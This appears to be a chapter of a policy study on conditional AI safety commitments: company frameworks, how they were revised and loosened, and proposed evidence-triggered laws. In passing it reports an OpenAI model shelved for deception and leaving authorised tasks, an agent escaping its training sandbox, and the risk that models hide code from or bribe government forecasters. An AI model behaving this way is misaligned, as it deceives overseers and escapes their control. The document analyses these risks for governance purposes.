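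OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks within months of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. By mid-2024 the three policies differed mainly in how firmly they tied a response to each threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Thresholds | Capability levels, each matched to an ASL | "High" and "critical" levels in four categories of risk | Critical Capability Levels |
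| Response | The safeguards for that ASL | No release if risk is above "medium" after safeguards; no further development if it is above "high" | Safeguards chosen case by case |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | Pause, or add protocols such as more precise warning tests |

In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, sixteen companies pledged to publish frameworks of this kind before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Each company could choose its own thresholds. In *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how the frameworks have changed, Zhu counts twelve developers that have published one since the summit.

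### The first year's lapses

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance with the policy in October 2024, and its page tracking the policy lists four lapses (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced some of the tests named in the policy without amending the policy, and left out some basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It had also not designed its tests in one area to establish the required safety margin.

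That margin was meant to give warning well ahead of a dangerous model. The policy set it at a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. But Anthropic's techniques were not good enough to predict with confidence what a model trained with six times as much effective compute would be able to do. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect that month, replaced the number with informal estimates.

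Version 2.0 also removed a trigger for stronger safeguards. The first policy had called for them if a model showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive on its own, but Version 2.0 required only further tests and faster preparation. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that it no longer thought those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for ASL-3.

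A third change made the policy stricter. Instead of using fixed tests, the company had to make a positive case that each model was well short of a threshold. If it could not, it would add safeguards by default.

### Safeguards without proof

Because of that default, Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that its newest model had crossed the weapons threshold. The safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that check what users type and what the main model writes, and block dangerous content.

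Earlier that month Anthropic had narrowed what ASL-3 required. Version 2.2 of the policy no longer required the company to protect its model weights from theft by sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users with access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get that access through a jailbreak than through theft. The reasoning is plausible, but the change shows that a company can relax its own requirement shortly before it has to meet it.

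Anthropic considers ASL-3 one of the policy's successes because the requirement pushed it to develop better classifiers. It also acknowledges that the burden of adding the safeguards was reasonable. Since the company could add them and still release the model, the episode shows that it would follow an easy commitment under uncertainty, but gives little evidence about whether it would have followed a harder one.

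### Three reasons for dropping the pause

The expensive commitments were getting closer. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0, which no longer promised that the company would pause on its own. Anthropic gave three reasons:

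1. Test results were too ambiguous to settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Even laboratory trials left the question about weapons open, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
2. The political climate had turned against regulation. Governments were putting competitiveness and growth first, and safety had made little headway at the federal level in the United States.
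3. One company could not build some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND describes a security standard meant to stop the most capable state attackers, and considers it "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

In May 2025, Anthropic treated ambiguous test results as a reason to add safeguards, but the ambiguity weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to do the same. The obstacle to acting alone was the cost of the later safeguards. Anthropic recalls that in 2023 it already expected some of these to be difficult or impossible for one company, and hoped that governments would be cooperating by the time they were needed. The original promise therefore depended on a political forecast that the policy did not state as a condition.

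Anthropic could have technically kept the promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but it rejected this option because that would have defeated the policy's purpose. In the new text, it argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for, so it changed a rule based on evidence partly because of a forecast.

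### What remains conditional

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, in force since July, as its current policy. The policy separates what the company plans to do regardless from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds promises that depend on competitors. The first two of these promises apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automating AI research.

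| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or is about to | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all those with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
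| Strong evidence that one of them has a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires a delay only when competitors are far behind or demonstrably careful. It does not require one if a close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether that competitor is careful. This may well be the usual situation, since OpenAI and Google are also building advanced models. Karnofsky's escape clause would have suspended a general promise to pause in this situation, but Version 3.4 makes no general promise. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, which leaves the decision to its discretion.

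The indicator has also changed. Anthropic used to need evidence about its own models, which it could test. It now also needs evidence about its competitors' plans and safeguards, and expects that it will often have too little to know which promise applies. If a competitor publishes good evidence of its safeguards, Anthropic is more likely to be bound to match them, so companies that want to slow down together have a reason to be open.

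Some other promises do not depend on competitors. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, at least one external reviewer must see the full version and comment publicly. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but calls these public targets and "not hard commitments".

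### A threshold met by expectation

A model crosses the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company as a whole can also cross it if AI progress becomes twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, the automation of research is plausibly one of the reasons, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

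Doubling here means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and a threefold improvement in algorithms, which together make a ninefold increase. A year at double speed would bring an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The company clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, when it acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

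*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces Anthropic's statements about this threshold in the documents for its stock market launch. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it reported that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models.

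The policy requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling, so an expectation is enough. Zinner points out that by the time test results show faster progress, the research behind it is already over. Acting on an expectation gives more lead time, but it relies on the kind of forecast that an evidence condition was supposed to replace. According to Zinner, Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

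On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how well a model follows human intentions and values). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he called the decision proactive and denied that an incident had prompted it. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

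Anthropic paused voluntarily nine months after giving up its promise to pause. This counts against the view that it dropped the promise because it would never slow down. But the company itself decides when it has made enough progress, so outsiders cannot predict what would end the delay or cause another. Its shares rose by about 7 percent that morning, so investors did not react badly to a short delay.

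### Who judges the evidence

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees, must also approve the assessment. An outside reviewer can criticise it but cannot stop the company from going ahead. American bank supervisors have less freedom, since they need the FDIC's written agreement to keep a bank open once its capital is almost gone.

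Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much judgement these commitments involve. In one part, Anthropic argues that there is a low risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, the first of which is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. The report also includes a review of the argument written by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

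METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low in July 2026, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, Anthropic could publish the same reassuring finding after the risk had grown.

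The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company had the right to cut parts of their review or veto its publication, but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed only minor wording and some details of method after its comments. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

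METR had more access when it reviewed the part on automated research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the 10 November filing, agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by 15 July. In its public report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version. In the ninefold example, that would mean a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

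Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then. Because the measurement is so uncertain, the finding depends largely on who makes it. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. METR has therefore questioned Anthropic's reasoning more often than its conclusions, and under the policy neither kind of disagreement changes what the company must do.

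### Changes that companies did not announce

A company that writes its own rule can also loosen it without saying so. Zhu collected every public version he could find of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with what each company published about its changes. He compared twelve pairs of successive versions and recorded whether each commitment had become stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document or stayed the same. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn of the change and its direction.

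For eight of the pairs, the company had published such an account without marking every edit in the text.

| Type of change | Number | Not fully identified in the company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 130 (70%) |
| Strengthened | 54 | 28 (52%) |
| Added | 151 | 94 (62%) |

The last column includes partly announced changes, such as when a company says it has made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive but does not list which ones. If those count as announced, companies left out 30 percent of all changes instead of 64 percent. By the usual statistical test, the gap between weaker and stronger commitments is unlikely to be due to chance, but changes within one revision are not independent, which makes the test less reliable. The gap also appeared in seven of the eight pairs, which is more persuasive.

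The study's main weakness is its coding. Claude models, which are made by one of the companies in the study, did the first pass and most of the later checks. Zhu settled the disputed cases himself, and no other person coded the changes independently. He also warns that the results don't prove concealment, because the staff who write these accounts may be more interested in what they have added.

For most of its revisions, Anthropic has published a marked-up text showing every edit, but it did not for version 3.0, the largest. Zhu counts 86 material changes in that version, of which 56 weakened, removed or moved a commitment and four strengthened one. In its account of the revision, Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its promises but did not mention 27 of the changes. One of these removed a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

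### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two companies also loosened their frameworks. When OpenAI replaced the trial version of its framework, it weakened, removed or moved 30 commitments and strengthened two, by Zhu's count. It replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with an option to use outside evaluators, and did not mention this among the twelve items in its list of changes. The new version, published in April 2025, also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI adopted this clause ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

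Google DeepMind's record is more mixed. One of its thresholds originally applied to models that could speed up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. A later version compares progress only with "historical rates", which gives the company more room to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Google DeepMind said at the time that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. In its next revision, however, it strengthened ten commitments and weakened, removed or moved six.

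OpenAI has held a model back, but apparently not because of a threshold in its framework. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and had difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

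These are faults in how the model behaves. The thresholds Karnofsky described in the trial version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, concern dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, and the reported reasons included none of those. OpenAI may well have applied a written internal standard, but outsiders could hardly have predicted the decision from the published thresholds. OpenAI, like Anthropic in its six-week delay, held back when its published conditions did not clearly require it.

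### Critics and defenders of Anthropic

Most of the public argument has been about Anthropic, which had promised the most. Shortly before its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a public statement criticising the risks the company was taking. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the group's newsletter, more than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. Nolan reports that the signatories said Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and that more than 100 protesters gathered outside its offices on the day of the launch. Some safety researchers who had broken with the company accused it of pushing the industry towards AI systems that build their own successors.

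In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top". He argues that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, it attracts recruits and customers, and other companies copy the practice to compete for them. He considers a complete halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

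That last promise is also an if-then commitment, but its indicator is what the company's leaders believe. Nobody outside Anthropic can observe that belief, and the leaders have strong commercial reasons not to form it. The argument about other companies has better support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But companies that copy a leader's strict promises may also copy its decision to relax them.

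Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, and finds the competition for recruits useful. He objects that a leading company also draws others into a faster race to build more powerful AI. He thinks the benefits don't justify this as long as the industry's best safety practices remain "woefully inadequate". This disagreement is about how dangerous the technology is, and a better-drafted commitment would not resolve it.

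### Would conditions from 2020 already be met?

Some people argue that AI has already met the conditions a cautious person would have written in 2020 and that developers carried on anyway. They are partly right. Anthropic notes that language models were still essentially chat interfaces in September 2023. Models can now browse the web, write and run code, use computers and carry out long tasks on their own. A 2020 rule requiring strict controls on any AI system with these abilities would have taken effect by now.

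Anyone who now makes up a condition that could have been set in 2020 already knows what AI has achieved since, and can choose one that it has met. Conditions written down in advance make a fairer test, but there are few of them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The charter named nobody to judge those odds, and OpenAI still competes with Anthropic and Google.

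The conditions in Anthropic's policies are more specific, and the company has treated them in different ways. It added safeguards when it could no longer rule out that its models could give dangerous weapons advice. It downgraded the trigger for models that might survive on their own. When it met the threshold for automating AI research, no automatic pause followed because it had already changed the response tied to that threshold.

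The downgraded trigger is the most useful comparison for the claim about 2020. Anthropic concluded after a year that it had set the trigger too low, so by its account the original would have produced a false alarm. Someone writing in 2020, with even less experience of these systems, could easily have made the same mistake. A critic could reply that people get used to each new ability and then decide it was never dangerous. The absence of a disaster so far does not show which view is right, because a rule meant to prevent rare catastrophes could rightly take effect in many years when nothing goes wrong.

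## Proposals to make AI law depend on evidence

The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws for the developers of the most advanced AI models. These laws mainly set out which developers must assess risks, publish plans and report incidents, largely based on how much computing power was used to train a model. None requires a regulator to restrict a model when a test gives a stated result. Three proposals from 2026 would make more of the rules depend on evidence. One would delay an AI law until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Another would pause development when the forecast risk of disaster rises too high. The third would stop developers from building more capable models until they show that their safeguards are adequate.

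### What the laws make conditional

The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The threshold is a trigger, since these duties apply to a model above it without any official finding. The rule also has an escape clause, because a developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for example after a warning from its panel of scientists.

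The act is much less definite about what happens if a test goes badly. The Commission may evaluate a model itself, and if the results raise serious concern, it may ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The act doesn't specify any result that would require the Commission to do either.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU AI Act's threshold. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they identify and respond to dangerous capabilities, and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Each company chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer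 breaks its own framework.

This gives some legal force to the companies' if-then commitments. But a developer can still rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the law did not prevent the change.

New York came closer to requiring a response. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That wording leaves as much to judgement as the "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable" duties in the 1890 tariff. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version that drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. This version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

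Computing power is a convenient indicator because a developer can estimate it before training begins and there is little room to argue about the result. But it measures what went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computing. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, algorithms improve threefold. At that rate, a developer could match a model at California's threshold about two years later with a tenth of the computing, and the law would not cover the new model. The Commission can amend the European threshold. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year from 2027, and the legislature will decide.

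### How much evidence should a law need?

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, called for researchers to understand AI's risks better, developers to disclose more, and governments to set up ways of detecting harm early. It also proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a particular capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses. Lawmakers could then debate those responses before anyone knew which conditions would arise.

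Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell answered calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* the following year. They agreed that evidence is indispensable, but warned that requiring too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They cited the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985, which both called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies also control most of the access that researchers need, so a government that waits for proof depends partly on the companies to supply it.

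Demands for more evidence are sometimes justified. Congress kept saccharin on the market in 1977 and asked for more research, which eventually suggested that the tumours found in rats did not indicate a risk to people. People remember tobacco because the warnings were right, so these two examples can't show how often a demand for more evidence is a stalling tactic.

The argument about how much evidence to require does not depend on the history. In the earlier one-year example, a restriction cost 10 and prevented harm of 100, so it was worth imposing whenever the chance of danger was above 10 percent. A regulator that waited until danger was more likely than not would do nothing at 40 percent, accepting an expected loss of 40 to avoid a cost of 10. Lawmakers can make the same mistake with a conditional rule if they require proof of danger before the restriction applies.

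Casper and colleagues propose first passing laws that produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such laws, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues also wanted more transparency, so the two sides disagree more about what governments should do in the meantime than about what evidence to collect. California's law follows the proposals they share, requiring published frameworks and incident reports and protecting whistleblowers. It has no counterpart to the blueprint, so if the reports that reach the Office of Emergency Services are alarming, the legislature will have to decide what to do from scratch.

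### Three ways to fill the gap

The three proposals of 2026 watch very different things.

| | Automatability trigger | Insider forecasts | Capability limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The cost of complying with the rule | The forecast probability of named disasters | Perplexity, a score for predicting text, with other measurements |
| Finder of fact | Someone would have to certify the cost | AI forecasters run by or for the government | Nobody named |
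| Response | The rule takes effect | A pause in frontier development and a human audit | No model beyond the limit until safeguards are adequate |
| Likely evasion | Keeping compliance expensive | Hiding records from the forecasters | Improving models in ways that the score misses |

### A law that waits until compliance is cheap

The first design comes from the Institute for Law & AI. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) say they disagree with each other about how strictly to regulate AI. Both expect AI systems to take over much of the work that regulation creates, such as running safety tests, compiling reports, watching for incidents and notifying regulators. A law could therefore include an "automatability trigger" that delays its requirements until automation has brought the cost of compliance below a level fixed in advance.

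California estimated that complying with its consumer privacy law would initially cost about $55 billion, and one study that O'Keefe and Frazier cite found that the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. Compliance costs burden small companies most, so an early law can protect the large companies it was meant to restrain.

The design avoids the dispute about danger by measuring the cost of the restriction instead. In the one-year example, person B opposed a restriction that cost 10 because B expected a loss of only 2 from doing nothing. If automation cut the cost to 1, B would accept the restriction at once, without any test for danger. The design suits person A less well, because A wants protection now. If the danger has a 30 percent chance of arriving each year, as A believes, and the cost takes three years to fall far enough, the danger has about a 66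 percent chance of arriving first. A would accept the trigger only if the alternative was a longer wait or no law.

The timing might work out, since the same progress that makes AI more dangerous also makes it better at compliance paperwork. But a model could become able to help someone build a weapon before any software can reliably audit that model for a few thousand dollars.

A trigger based on the cost of compliance suits some rules better than others. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as producing reports, from substantive ones, such as redesigning a product. A company that has to hold back a finished model loses revenue even if software makes the paperwork cheap. The law professor Paul Ohm expects automation to bring the cost of compliance close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think more of the cost will remain. A duty to test and report could take effect fairly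 soon, while a duty to pause might never become cheap enough to take effect.

Companies that dislike a law could try to keep its trigger from being met. The leading developers are well placed to build compliance tools, but they could refuse to sell them or insist that every report needs expensive human review. California's nuclear ban has a similar weakness, because only the federal government can approve a way to dispose of the waste. Any competent firm could build a compliance tool, however, and would profit from selling it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that governments support that market.

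Software that produces a plausible but wrong safety report for $100 would also satisfy a cost threshold, so the law would need a standard of accuracy as well as a price. Accuracy matters even more because O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that proper use of a compliance tool could count as evidence that a company has complied.

### A pause that follows from a forecast

The second design does aim at danger, by having the regulator act on the estimated probability of a disaster. Abaluck (2026), an economist, proposes it in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*. Abaluck objects to commitments like Karnofsky's because they take effect only when a model shows a dangerous capability, which may be a poor guide to the danger or may appear only after a dangerous change in some ability that nobody was measuring.

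The procedure would work as follows:

1. A government agency or its contractor builds several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on top of different frontier models.
2. The evaluators get read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer.
3. Each one independently forecasts the probability of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if current plans go ahead.
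4. If the probability passes a threshold, the regulator pauses further development of frontier models, and people carry out a thorough audit.
5. Development resumes when the forecast probability of disaster, assuming it resumes, has fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a betting market. In his example, evaluators assume that OpenAI releases a future model, GPT-7, to general users before 1 June 2028 without enhanced safeguards against biological misuse. They then forecast the chance that, by 1 June 2029, at least a million people will have died in an incident in which access to GPT-7 played a substantial part. The forecast assumes the release because an evaluator that expected the regulator to step in would otherwise report a low risk, and the regulator would then see no need to step in. McKitrick's tax certificates had a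 similar problem, since their prices depended on both the climate and the chance of repeal.

An evidence condition was supposed to replace forecasts, but Abaluck's rule relies on one. Karnofsky's rule let A and B keep their own views about when the danger would come and wait for the test, whereas Abaluck's requires them to defer to the evaluators. If the threshold is 10 percent and the evaluators report 5, A, who believes the figure is 30, will think they are complacent, while B, who believes it is 2, will think they are alarmist. Neither will have seen any event that settles the matter. A and B can still agree on the procedure beforehand, but only if each trusts the evaluators more than their own judgement.

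They deserve some trust because they would see far more than any outsider, could update daily, and would not work for the companies they judge. Anthropic also relied on an expectation when it reported in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research, but that expectation was its own. Abaluck would give that judgement to someone else and publish the resulting probabilities on a dashboard.

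### Can anyone check the forecasts?

Abaluck requires the evaluators to demonstrate their accuracy against human forecasters before anyone relies on them. He compares forecasters by Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70 percent to an event that occurs scores 0.09. The best language models' scores improved between 2024 and 2025–26. Abaluck judges these models comparable to the median member of the public but still behind "superforecasters", people with exceptional forecasting records. The human scores all come from July 2024, so he linked the two periods using models that took part in both.

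A good Brier score is little evidence that a forecaster can tell a small risk from a very small one. If the true chance of a disaster is 1 percent and an evaluator estimates 10 percent, the error could lead a regulator to halt an industry by mistake, but it adds only 0.0081 to the evaluator's expected score. That is about half the 0.015 gap that Abaluck found between two ordinary language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

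Waiting to see whether a disaster happens would not settle the disagreement quickly either. Suppose one evaluator puts the risk at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 10 percent. A year without a disaster is 1.1 times as likely if the first evaluator is right. After three such years, the evidence would favour the first evaluator by only 1.33 to 1, and it would take about 31 to reach 20 to 1.

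Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on related events that happen more often than disasters. They could forecast release dates, less serious security incidents, or how well an unreleased model will do on a benchmark. He also suggests forecasting performance on tasks closer to the feared event. For example, Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to speed up code that trains a small neural network, and the model made it about 52 times faster, compared with 4 times for a skilled person. Evaluators could predict how much future models will speed up the training of larger networks. Such tests would expose bad forecasters, but evaluators who do well on them might still fail to predict a pandemic, which also depends on terrorists, laboratories and governments.

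The pause creates another gap in the record. If the evaluators report a high risk and the regulator blocks the release, nobody can score their forecast of what the release would have caused. This leaves the most important forecasts unchecked. An evaluator that raised false alarms could keep doing so, and each pause would appear to have prevented a disaster.

Abaluck leaves the threshold to later work. He says a 10 percent risk of extinction within a year would clearly require action, and that even a modest risk of extinction could justify a shutdown. He also suggests that evaluators who track several disasters might report the highest of the probabilities as the headline figure. That figure could understate the overall risk. If five independent disasters each have a 4 percent probability, the highest is 4 percent, but the chance that at least one occurs is about 18 percent.

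A high forecast also doesn't show that pausing will help. If the chance of a disaster is 10 percent with a release and 9 percent without it, perhaps because other models are nearly as dangerous, the release adds one percentage point of risk. Abaluck acknowledges that a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed but not which action is right. He still prefers it to forecasts of what each policy would achieve, because those depend heavily on the policy's details.

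### Hiding from the forecasters

A developer that expected a bad forecast would have a reason to hide worrying documents. Abaluck proposes audits to check that records are complete, along with large fines, loss of the right to train or release models, and criminal liability for deliberate concealment. A developer could also avoid the forecast without breaking the rules, by making sure its release didn't meet the forecast's condition. The forecast in the GPT-7 example covers a release without enhanced safeguards, so a company that adopted weak versions of the listed safeguards could argue that the forecast no longer applied to it.

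A less familiar problem is that a capable model might itself hide code from the evaluators or offer them something in return for a reassuring forecast. Abaluck would use evaluators built on models from different sources, keep developers from knowing which ones, and treat any detected communication between the two sides as grounds for harsh intervention. He doubts that anyone can entirely prevent models from concealing things, and wants evaluators to allow for this in their forecasts.

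To protect company secrets, the evaluators under Abaluck's rule would run on isolated machines and release only probabilities, with their explanations sealed for the regulator. This secrecy has a drawback, because a company would have to stop work over a figure whose reasons its rivals, its investors and perhaps its own staff could not read. When Germany's emergency brake closed a district, by comparison, anyone could look up the number of infections.

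Given these weaknesses, a forecast is a better trigger for an inspection than for a pause. A mistaken inspection does little harm, and inspectors may find evidence that both A and B would accept. Abaluck instead puts the pause before the audit, which makes sense only if the danger could arrive before an audit was finished.

### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

The third proposal comes from a developer, OpenAI. *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, was published on 30 November 2026 and calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each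 one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

OpenAI says it wants shared rules because a cautious developer otherwise falls behind. It says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

To measure capability, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, which they call their "closest approximation of model IQ". Language models predict text one piece at a time. If a model gave probability *p*ᵢ to the piece that actually came next, and the text has *N* pieces, then

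loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and perplexity = *e*^loss.

Suppose a text has three pieces and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, which is equivalent, on average, to guessing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the simple skill of predicting text is the source of the intelligence that other training methods mostly put to use.

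Perplexity has an advantage over the computing thresholds in today's laws because it reflects efficiency gains that improve the first stage of training, which a count of operations misses. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using computing more efficiently.

Comparing models from different companies is harder. Models divide text into pieces differently, and one that uses larger pieces makes fewer but harder predictions. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 100. If one divides it into 50 pieces and the other into 40, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. A regulator could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but it would also need a text that none of the models had been trained on. OpenAI used part of its own codebase, which it could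 not easily share with its rivals, and it admits that the sample was small.

The score also has no natural point that corresponds to human ability. To turn "not too far beyond people" into a number, someone would have to decide how low perplexity can go before people can no longer supervise a model, which is the disputed question.

Timing would be difficult too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. At the new pace, a limit set 0.05 below the latest model's value would give developers less than four months to prepare safeguards, compared with more than two years at the old pace.

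Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. An existing agreement might provide a forum for these questions. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six companies made at the White House in September. Altman has suggested that work on perplexity could further that accord, but the accord is voluntary. Barrett and Dannenberg's students respected a threshold when crossing it cost them money, but so far there is no penalty for crossing the limit Altman and Brockman propose.

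### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan replied for Anthropic four days later. He accepted that loss is an excellent research tool, partly because it helps predict how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. A limit on loss could therefore give a warning before the model is finished. But loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the second stage, so the limit can stop the weaker of two models instead of the stronger, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 showed.

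Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar perplexities. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from the second stage of training and from models that reason at length before answering. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

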